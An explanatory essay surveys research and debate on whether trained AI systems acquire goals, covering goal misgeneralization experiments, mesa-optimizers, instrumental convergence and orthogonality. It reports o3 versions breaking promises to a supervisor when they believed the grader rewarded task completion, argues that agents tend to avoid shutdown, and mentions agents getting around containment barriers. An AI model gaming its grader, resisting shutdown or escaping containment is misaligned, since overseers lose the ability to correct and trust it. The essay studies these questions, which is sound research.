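In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an *optimizer* as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training searches through possible weights in this way, and it might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". It scores its plans against a *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the training objective. Once training ends, only the mesa-objective affects what the network does, so in new surroundings it could skilfully pursue the wrong outcome. Nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimizer at the time.

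The AI researcher Alex Turner made a related argument in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a clever enough agent trained on reward need not try to get reward, though many people had assumed it would. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that spotted the rubbish and picked it up. Training would make the robot seek button presses only if thoughts about the button had helped bring about the reward.

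The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement may be partly about which algorithms people have in mind. DQN, which plays Atari games, picks the move it predicts will bring the most reward, so it is designed to pursue reward, or at least its own estimate of reward. Turner was writing about networks trained by the formula above, which need not contain any such estimate.

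Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a network has no notion of reward early in training, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. But language models have already learned about reward from human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 of these levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the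 end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

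The end wall was another possible target, since the coin had always been beside it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

The network also had a second output, the critic, which predicted future reward. The training program used these predictions to judge the agent's moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. Training on a single reward had therefore left one network with two different proxies, one in the part that chose the moves and another in the part that evaluated them.

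CoinRun is better evidence that the agent failed to learn the intended goal than that it learned another one. "Go right, and jump when something is in the way" could describe a habit as easily as a goal. A second experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence that an agent learned a different goal. The researchers trained an agent on mazes with cheese always in the top right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner in mazes it had never seen, where the route may first lead left or down.

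### What decides between equally rewarded goals

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for moved coins, and more variation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

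If the levels that reveal a wrong goal are too rare, training may do little to correct it. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand, and an agent that only goes right misses it every time. Its average reward falls by only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging agents by their *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent got. The regret is 10 in the level where the coin is somewhere else, so training to reduce the largest regret would concentrate on that level. The paper proves that nearly maximising average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, whereas nearly minimising the largest expected regret can't. In grid worlds, existing training methods based on regret were more robust than the standard one, although they didn't always find the best policy.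 Such methods still need training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

When the rewards don't distinguish between goals, the one a network learns depends on which is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training rewards didn't favor either choice, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

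An agent can also learn to pursue as a goal something that was useful only as a means. In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had already collected.

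In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent like this behaves erratically whenever it meets something new. They trained each of 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross, or first one and then another. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

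To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and predicted that the agent would choose *A* over *B* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of *A* − score of *B*)))

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* about 73% of the time and *A* over *C* about 88%. When scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent.

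Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, the opposite of what the yellow gem might suggest. Agents that had first learned to seek one object also still favoured its features after 3 million steps of training on another. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned less about the new feature. The order of the two rounds could therefore affect what an agent ended up preferring. This matters for language models because they are also trained in stages, but a maze agent that starts from random weights is a very simple stand-in for them.

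### Language models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model experiment much like CoinRun. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by their position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

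Language models can learn a proxy that wasn't available to the CoinRun agent. They can represent the *grader*, the automatic process that scores their attempts, and do whatever they think it rewards. In ordinary training, this behavior looks the same as doing what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

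The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

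The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The models also sided with the grader more often as training went on in coding tasks with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed little when other authorities, such as users and EU law, conflicted. Neither version of o3 had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that people used.

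These results count against the view that reinforcement learning shapes only how a model does its tasks and never makes it care about being graded. But they don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and their test can't distinguish these motives. Turner's claim was also narrower. He was writing about agents that would choose the reward signal over everything that normally comes with it, and a model that breaks a promise to finish a task isn't necessarily doing that.

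Moving the coin away from the end of the level corrected the CoinRun agent, but developers can't correct this proxy by varying the training tasks. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get a high reward in every task.

### Moving the target inside a maze-solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

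The network's choice depended on the maze. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

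Partway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers set a single number in one of those 11 grids to 5.5, the network often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese steered the network better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

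In another test, the researchers replaced the activity in all 11 grids with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in that maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

This edit is much more precise than replacing the activity in every layer, as the researchers had to do in the grid experiment to change the language model's moves. Mini and colleagues describe the edit as finding and redirecting the network's goal, but it seems to affect something closer to a belief than a want, because the network still tends to go wherever it detects cheese. In this respect it is like a change to the language model's map of its grid. An edit that made the network prefer the corner to cheese it could still detect would be closer to changing a want.

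### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the rules or any instruction to plan. They would say that it planned only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

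Researchers used simple probes to read from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five moves, these routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to search.

They then altered the network's plans in 200 levels that had a short route and a long route. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route and a direction pattern to the first square of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and still solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect 27.8% of the time. When they changed the planned route of a box instead, they succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

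In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same design plans. The network extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, leaving room for another. When two routes compete, the more strongly active one suppresses the other.

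The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the values the network assigns to routes do not depend on length. It still tends to choose short routes, because these usually connect to the target first. The researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this one's values differ from its training reward in a harmless way.

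The evidence for planning is strong, and it confirms the 2019 theory's claim that training could produce a network that searches. It is less clear whether the network has an objective "explicitly represented" inside it, as Hubinger and colleagues required. The nearest thing is activity that spreads out from the target squares, but this might be part of the search procedure rather than a separate standard for judging plans.

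Planning is also different from having a stable goal. A navigation app plans a route to any address without favouring one. The CoinRun agent kept going right in level after level, but nobody has shown that it planned, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. To find out whether the Sokoban network has a stable goal, researchers would have to separate getting boxes onto targets from whatever went with it in training, as the CoinRun experiments separated reaching the coin from going right, and see which one the network plans for.

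### Is training like evolution?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated their theory by comparing evolution to a training process and treating human brains as the mesa-optimizers it had produced. They added in a footnote that the analogy would probably not "live up to intense scrutiny".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the analogy with evolution. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that natural selection in effect trained our ancestors to reproduce but left people wanting proxies such as sweetness and sex. They expect that AI systems will likewise end up wanting things that only happened to accompany success in training.

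This argument is partly right. Human wants do differ from what natural selection favoured, and CoinRun is direct evidence of a similar gap in a neural network. But these examples don't show that an AI system's goals will usually be far from what its developers rewarded. That depends on whether training resembles evolution in the ways that produced the gap in humans.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly outrun the methods for keeping AI safe. Evolution changed genes, and genes set up a brain that then learned for itself. By Pope's estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. AI training, by contrast, directly changes the network that acts. Pope therefore thinks ancestral and modern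 humans are more like two separate training runs, in which the same learning process had different experiences to learn from, than like one trained network placed in an unfamiliar environment.

Evolution does differ in structure, because it worked on two levels, as in the simulations by Singh and colleagues. But Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't cover wants that need little learning. Babies like sweet tastes from birth because of selection that took place before there were sweet shops. The gap between what people want and what evolution selected for also existed before the modern world. Hunter-gatherers wanted food and sex, not copies of their genes. Contraception only made the difference obvious, just as moving the coin revealed what the CoinRun agent had already learned.

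CoinRun also shows that a gap between what training rewards and what an agent pursues doesn't require two levels of optimization. Training directly changed the weights that determined the agent's moves, and those weights stayed fixed when the coin moved. Pope could reply that he denied only that evolution gives us reason to expect *extreme* failures in AI, and that training on a few more varied game levels largely fixed this one. That reply is fair, but it relies on evidence about training and no longer on the differences between training and evolution.

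*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding one episode in human history doesn't justify rejecting evolution as evidence altogether, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection seems right as a reply to Pope's broadest conclusion. Evolution still produced creatures that didn't adopt its training target, even if it is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI.

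Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison for training than evolution is. Even within a lifetime, people don't simply make the signal that trains them their goal. A father's love for his daughter may owe much to his brain's reward system, yet he would refuse a drug that gave him the same signals in exchange for never seeing her again. But children often come to care about what their parents praise, such as telling the truth, so this comparison offers more hope than evolution does that training can instil an intended goal.

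Evolution could not give early animals a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen its use of any of them. Developers therefore have a better chance than evolution did of producing the goal they select for, but the model can instead learn to satisfy the grader, which may earn just as much reward.

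## Whether capability brings goals with it

Some researchers expect that an AI system that gets good enough at long, difficult tasks will want things, whatever its developers rewarded. Nate Soares argued for this in 2023, when language models did badly at large engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. He thought these were more or less the same fact. He reasoned that the world is large and full of surprises, so anything that reliably reaches a distant target must keep finding ways around obstacles and turning back toward the target. By "wanting" he meant only this behaviour, not a feeling. He didn't claim that such a system would want what its training rewarded.

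*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes steps between a thermostat and a planner. If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 67 degrees Fahrenheit, the heating keeps running, because nothing in the device predicts that heating should raise the reading. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, check inside, and come out to fetch the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back and checked again, and he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A beaver can probably do better still, using whatever means work to stop a leak in its dam.

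Each of these steps lets an animal cope with more kinds of obstacle, which explains why evolution would favour flexible steering long before any animal planned as people do. The clever wasp is better at getting crickets into burrows, but she need not want anything that the other wasp doesn't. The comparison shows that ability can help an animal pursue a goal, but not whether it could create one.

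### Answering a question and pursuing a goal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would do most to bring about X?" without pursuing X. Someone who asks it about Y instead will get an equally good answer. If wanting X only means proposing good strategies for X on request and adapting them to obstacles, users can change what the system wants by changing the request. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't easily control or test for. Christiano therefore thought Soares's argument could shift from one meaning of "want" to another.

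Defenders of Soares reply that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard project in advance. If a project has 20 steps and each can turn out in 10 ways, a complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results. In practice, someone has to consult the planner again after each result. The planner and whoever carries out its advice then form a system that keeps adjusting its actions to reach the target, even if the planner alone does not.

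This is true of the whole system, but the persistence can come from outside the planner. If an engineer asks the planner after every setback what would now get the power station built, the engineer supplies the target each time. Training doesn't have to give the planner the distant target either. Suppose a reviewer rates each hour of a model's work on a six-month project by how promising it looks. The model may learn to aim for the reviewer's approval rather than the finished project. Companies complete long projects in a similar way, with many employees who mainly want to satisfy their managers.

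Another reply is that people are slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to let the model run more of the loop itself. That makes it more likely that a single piece of software will do the steering, but the software can still get its target from an instruction.

How much a system's goal matters also depends on what the system can take into account. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone tipping over the board, because its search covers only chess positions. Suppose programmers extended the search to count being switched off as a loss, and added a move that prevents it. The program would then choose that move whenever it needed to avoid being switched off, even though its goal was still to win at chess.

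### Why a model of the world is not a want

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must have learned a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions if it takes a goal as an input and does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals with many steps. An observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

In a simplified case, pressing a lever lights a lamp with some unknown probability. We tell the agent to press it 100 times, and to bet beforehand on whether the lamp will light at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely result. If it bets on "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 29, and on "at most *k*" from 30 upward, the probability must be about 0.3. Repeating this for other actions and situations gives a model of what each action is likely to lead to. The model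 gets more accurate as the agent gets more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that only has to succeed one step ahead need not have such a model.

The theorem supports part of Soares's view, since a system can't be generally good at reaching distant outcomes by reflex. But the agents in the proof pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and the same knowledge of the lever would also help an agent keep the lamp dark. *If Anyone Builds It* separates a planner's world-model from its "outcome evaluator", the part that ranks the predicted outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such agents must have a world-model, but the evaluator can be as easy to change as a line of text. McShea's logician has an excellent model of the world and foresees exactly what the bear will do, but still doesn't move.

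### Money pumps and coherence

A different argument starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and 10 in cash. It pays 1 to swap C for B, 1 to swap B for A, and 1 to swap A for C, which leaves it with C again and only 7 in cash. After three cycles it would have 1 left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

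No set of numbers can represent this agent's preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and maximised the average utility weighted by probability. For example, an even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an average utility of 5. According to the *coherence argument*, capable agents will avoid sure losses, so they will come to act as if they were maximising a single utility function, which looks like having one unified goal.

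Rohin Shah pointed out that this conclusion constrains behaviour very little. Suppose a robot only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others, the robot maximises its expected utility perfectly, but it isn't steering toward anything. To get from coherence to goals in the ordinary sense, we have to assume that the utility function concerns outcomes in the world, such as a tidy room or a large bank balance, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

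Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can read it that way. The agent in the money pump might enjoy swapping and not mind losing the money, but if it does care about the money, it is making a mistake by its own standards. She sees three sources of pressure towards coherence. Agents have a reason to fix preferences that make them lose things they value, designers or selection processes geared to success would favour agents without such preferences, and coherent agents have some advantage over incoherent ones in competition.

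Grace's reply seems right, but the pressure it describes applies only to agents that already have preferences. That pressure is also only as strong as the losses they actually face, and few people ever encounter a money pump.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid every sure loss without having a single utility function. Someone may have no preference between a job as a diplomat and a job as a music teacher. She might still have none if the diplomat's salary were slightly higher, although she would prefer the higher-paid diplomatic job to the lower-paid one. Her preferences can't be represented by giving each of the three options a number, because the two diplomatic jobs would both need the same number as the teaching job, but the higher-paid one would need a higher number than the other.

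Such a person could still lose out by swapping the better-paid diplomatic job for the teaching job, and then the teaching job for the worse-paid diplomatic one. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one you have already turned down. Anyone who follows it avoids the loss without deciding whether diplomacy is better than teaching.

The rule makes her act a little more like a utility maximiser over time. Once she has given up the better-paid post, she will refuse the worse-paid one, as if she preferred teaching to it. But an observer couldn't have predicted this from a utility function she had at the start, and the rule only requires her to remember what she turned down. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that sure losses would force capable agents to maximise expected utility, although to examine what would follow, he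 assumes that they do.

### Useful for almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone designed them not to. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such goals to petrol stations, where nearly all drivers sometimes stop whatever their destination.

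Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, because it suggests an urge that an agent might struggle to resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. Similarly, an agent might protect itself only because doing so serves another goal. Since software can copy itself, a program might even let one copy be deleted if another copy with the same final goal kept running.

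Bostrom's thesis is both that some things would help with most goals and that most agents would pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates these two claims. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe also assume that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

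He supports his optimism with a small test. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand what such an instruction leaves out, but it is weak evidence of how a model will act, because OpenAI's o3 broke promises in tests when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

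### Candy now or a choice later

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis mathematically. Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains it with a small example of an MDP (Markov decision process), a standard model of an agent moving between states. The agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays forever in whichever of the three states it picks, and it cares only about its long-run average reward.

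Suppose the three end states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Eat the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Eat the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three end states. The general proof uses the same kind of swapping. If candy is best under some set of rewards, swapping candy's reward with chocolate's makes waiting best. So whatever the rewards are, candy is best in at most half of their possible arrangements.

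Turner and colleagues define *power* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with candy gets one half on average. An agent that can still choose between two end states gets the higher of two such numbers, which averages two thirds. Waiting therefore keeps more power, and it is also best for more goals.

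The candy could instead be a state in which someone has switched the agent off. If the agent can reach the 999 other end states only by staying on, and each of the 1,000 states is equally likely to be its favourite, then the chance that being off is best is one in a thousand. This is the mathematical case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

The theorem doesn't show that power is useful in every situation. Turner notes that driving to the airport is a good first move for reaching most places on Earth, but not for someone whose private jet can land anywhere. The theorem also assumes that agents act optimally and can see everything relevant about their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the approach to agents that choose less than perfectly. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay calling it correct but "practically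 irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

### Does the count mean anything?

Thorstad shows how much the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of states that an agent can move among but never leave, each spent doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. But that reply relies on a view about what agents are likely to value, and not just on the number of states.

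In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a similar question without treating rewards as attached to a fixed set of states. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, picks her desires at random from all possible desires about how the world could be, and asks which choices she is likely to make. An option is convergent, in his weak sense, if she would choose it more often than chance. With three options, a 40% probability is enough, even though she would probably choose one of the other two.

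Gallow finds that Sia tends to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, gaining resources or improving her thinking. Having more choices later can overlap with staying alive, but they aren't the same, since an agent may care about what happens after it is gone, as a parent who buys life insurance does.

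A useful step may also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build better technology would keep you waiting. Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, even though it would help with his own ends, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that such steps would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about what Sia wants.

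Gallow considers agents with random desires, which are a strange guide to real systems, as he partly admits. Developers train AI to do jobs, and most jobs require a working computer until they are done. His criticism is strongest against the claim that we can predict danger without knowing anything about an agent's goals, and weaker when we know that the agent has a long task it couldn't finish if it were switched off.

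Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He proves that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. One option might give an agent a laboratory and another a newspaper, and which option gives it more power depends on what the agent wants to do. The thesis predicts more about an agent that could gain almost total control, because that would let it bring about nearly any outcome.

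Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents would protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that they need not, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. One reader of a forum post about the paper replied that this fits shallow goals better than things an agent really cares about. In a well-known example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he cares now about the people he would kill later. The reply seems right for any agent that cares about future outcomes and can see the change coming. But Gallow gives an odd exception, an agent called Sia who wants only to press the left button as often as possible. If pressing the left button makes her want to press the right one instead, she will still press the left one.

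All these arguments start with an agent that already has a final goal, so they can explain how that goal leads to others but not where it came from. Gallow says he is granting that Sia has desires, since one might wonder why an intelligent system needs any. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, objects that the thesis presumes agents must have goals. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is explicitly about agents whose final goals extend into the future. A system that cares only about answering the present question well has no reason to keep existing afterward.

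### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. For example, a brilliant planner could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a system might plan very well without understanding them.

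Jessica Taylor finds the words "could in principle" ambiguous. A genius that counts sand may be possible, as a very strange machine is, but far less likely to arise than other minds. The 2026 forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* focuses on this difference between what is possible and what is likely. It accepts that intelligence needn't bring morality and that weird minds are possible, but denies that a system that keeps improving itself would hold on to a crude goal such as making paperclips.

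The essay argues that the goal would become a burden. As the system's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human idea about bent wire, into its new understanding of matter. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do this, so it should win a long competition. The essay adds that human interests have grown with human understanding, so much that someone watching a rocket launch wouldn't guess it came from brains shaped to find food and mates.

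Critics answered that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, not which would win a competition. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but anyone predicting what actual AI systems will want also needs a view on which minds would win. Another reader pointed to ants, which flourish without much intelligence, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat cleverer ones. The essay concedes that the best objection is that a system with a crude goal might win control before any rival could exploit its weakness. People who come to love category theory also usually go on liking sugar, which suggests that growing understanding adds wants more readily than it removes them.

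*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the picture of an intelligent agent with one overriding goal. Language models learn from texts that express many different human aims and values, and the paper argues that having many values helps an intelligent system stay balanced in an unpredictable world. Several competing goals could restrain an agent, as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, but money would still be useful to him for most of the things he cares about.

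### Tasks that last a day

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Soares expected roughly this kind of success to come with wanting, and in his behavioural sense it has. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, found ways around barriers meant to contain them. Christiano's point has also held up. The same network that spends a day repairing one company's software will work just as hard on another company's, or write a poem, if the next user asks.

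The goal of repairing the software is the user's first, but it can also be the agent's for a while. A plumber can really want to stop a leak because a customer asked him to. He also wants to get paid and to see his children in the evening, and he will still want those things after he has fixed the leak. It is harder to establish whether an AI agent has any wants like these, which last beyond the task.

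An agent's goal usually seems to end with its task, since the instruction is gone and the weights haven't changed. Notes or unfinished files could preserve the goal if the agent or its user keeps them. A temporary goal can still cause trouble, because an agent with a day's work ahead has a reason to stay running until the evening. The longer its tasks become, the more often money, access or avoiding shutdown would help it finish them.

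A tendency stored in the weights could last much longer. One example is o3's tendency to side with the grader, which looks more like the plumber's wish to get paid than his wish to stop one leak. This tendency grew during reinforcement learning, but that training is also meant to make a model more capable, so we can't tell from the experiment on o3 whether capability or the particular rewards produced it.

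Changing an agent's instructions halfway through a task would help show whether its goal depends only on those instructions. If it does, the agent should drop the old task and start the new one. If the agent secretly continues the old task, or leaves notes so that a later session will finish it, something other than the instructions is maintaining the old goal. To find out whether capability is responsible, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger models trained on the same kinds of reward and see whether the stronger ones do this more often.

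## Where the apparent wants of language models come from

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", though the model has neither. It learned from text by people who wrote a great deal about what they wanted. To predict such text, a network has to predict what someone with a given want will say or do next. It can therefore produce a character who wants things, even though the network has never needed anything. Evolution has no close counterpart to this, because young animals already feel hunger before they start copying their parents.

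Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report the sugar answer and a simpler case in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a base model, which has had only pretraining, the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. David's ambition explains why the model wrote this, although the network had nothing to gain from the job.

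### Characters and the network that produces them

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. On this account, we can talk about a chatbot's desires much as we talk about Hamlet's. The paper compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, because the network doesn't settle on one character in advance. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others. If a conversation opens with a complaint about a night shift, the speaker might be a nurse, a baker or a security guard. Each new sentence rules some of them out, and running the same opening again can produce a different character.

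The models that companies sell behave more consistently than models that have only been pretrained. According to Marks and colleagues, the training that follows pretraining selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. In the simplest version of this idea, which they think is somewhat too strong, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

Suppose the network initially assigns a 90% probability to a competent and honest Assistant, 8% to a careless one and 2% to a malicious one. Developers then train it on an answer containing a security hole that nobody asked for. If the three characters would write such code 1%, 20% and 60% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious one from 2% to about 32%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three would have written it and the probabilities would hardly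 change.

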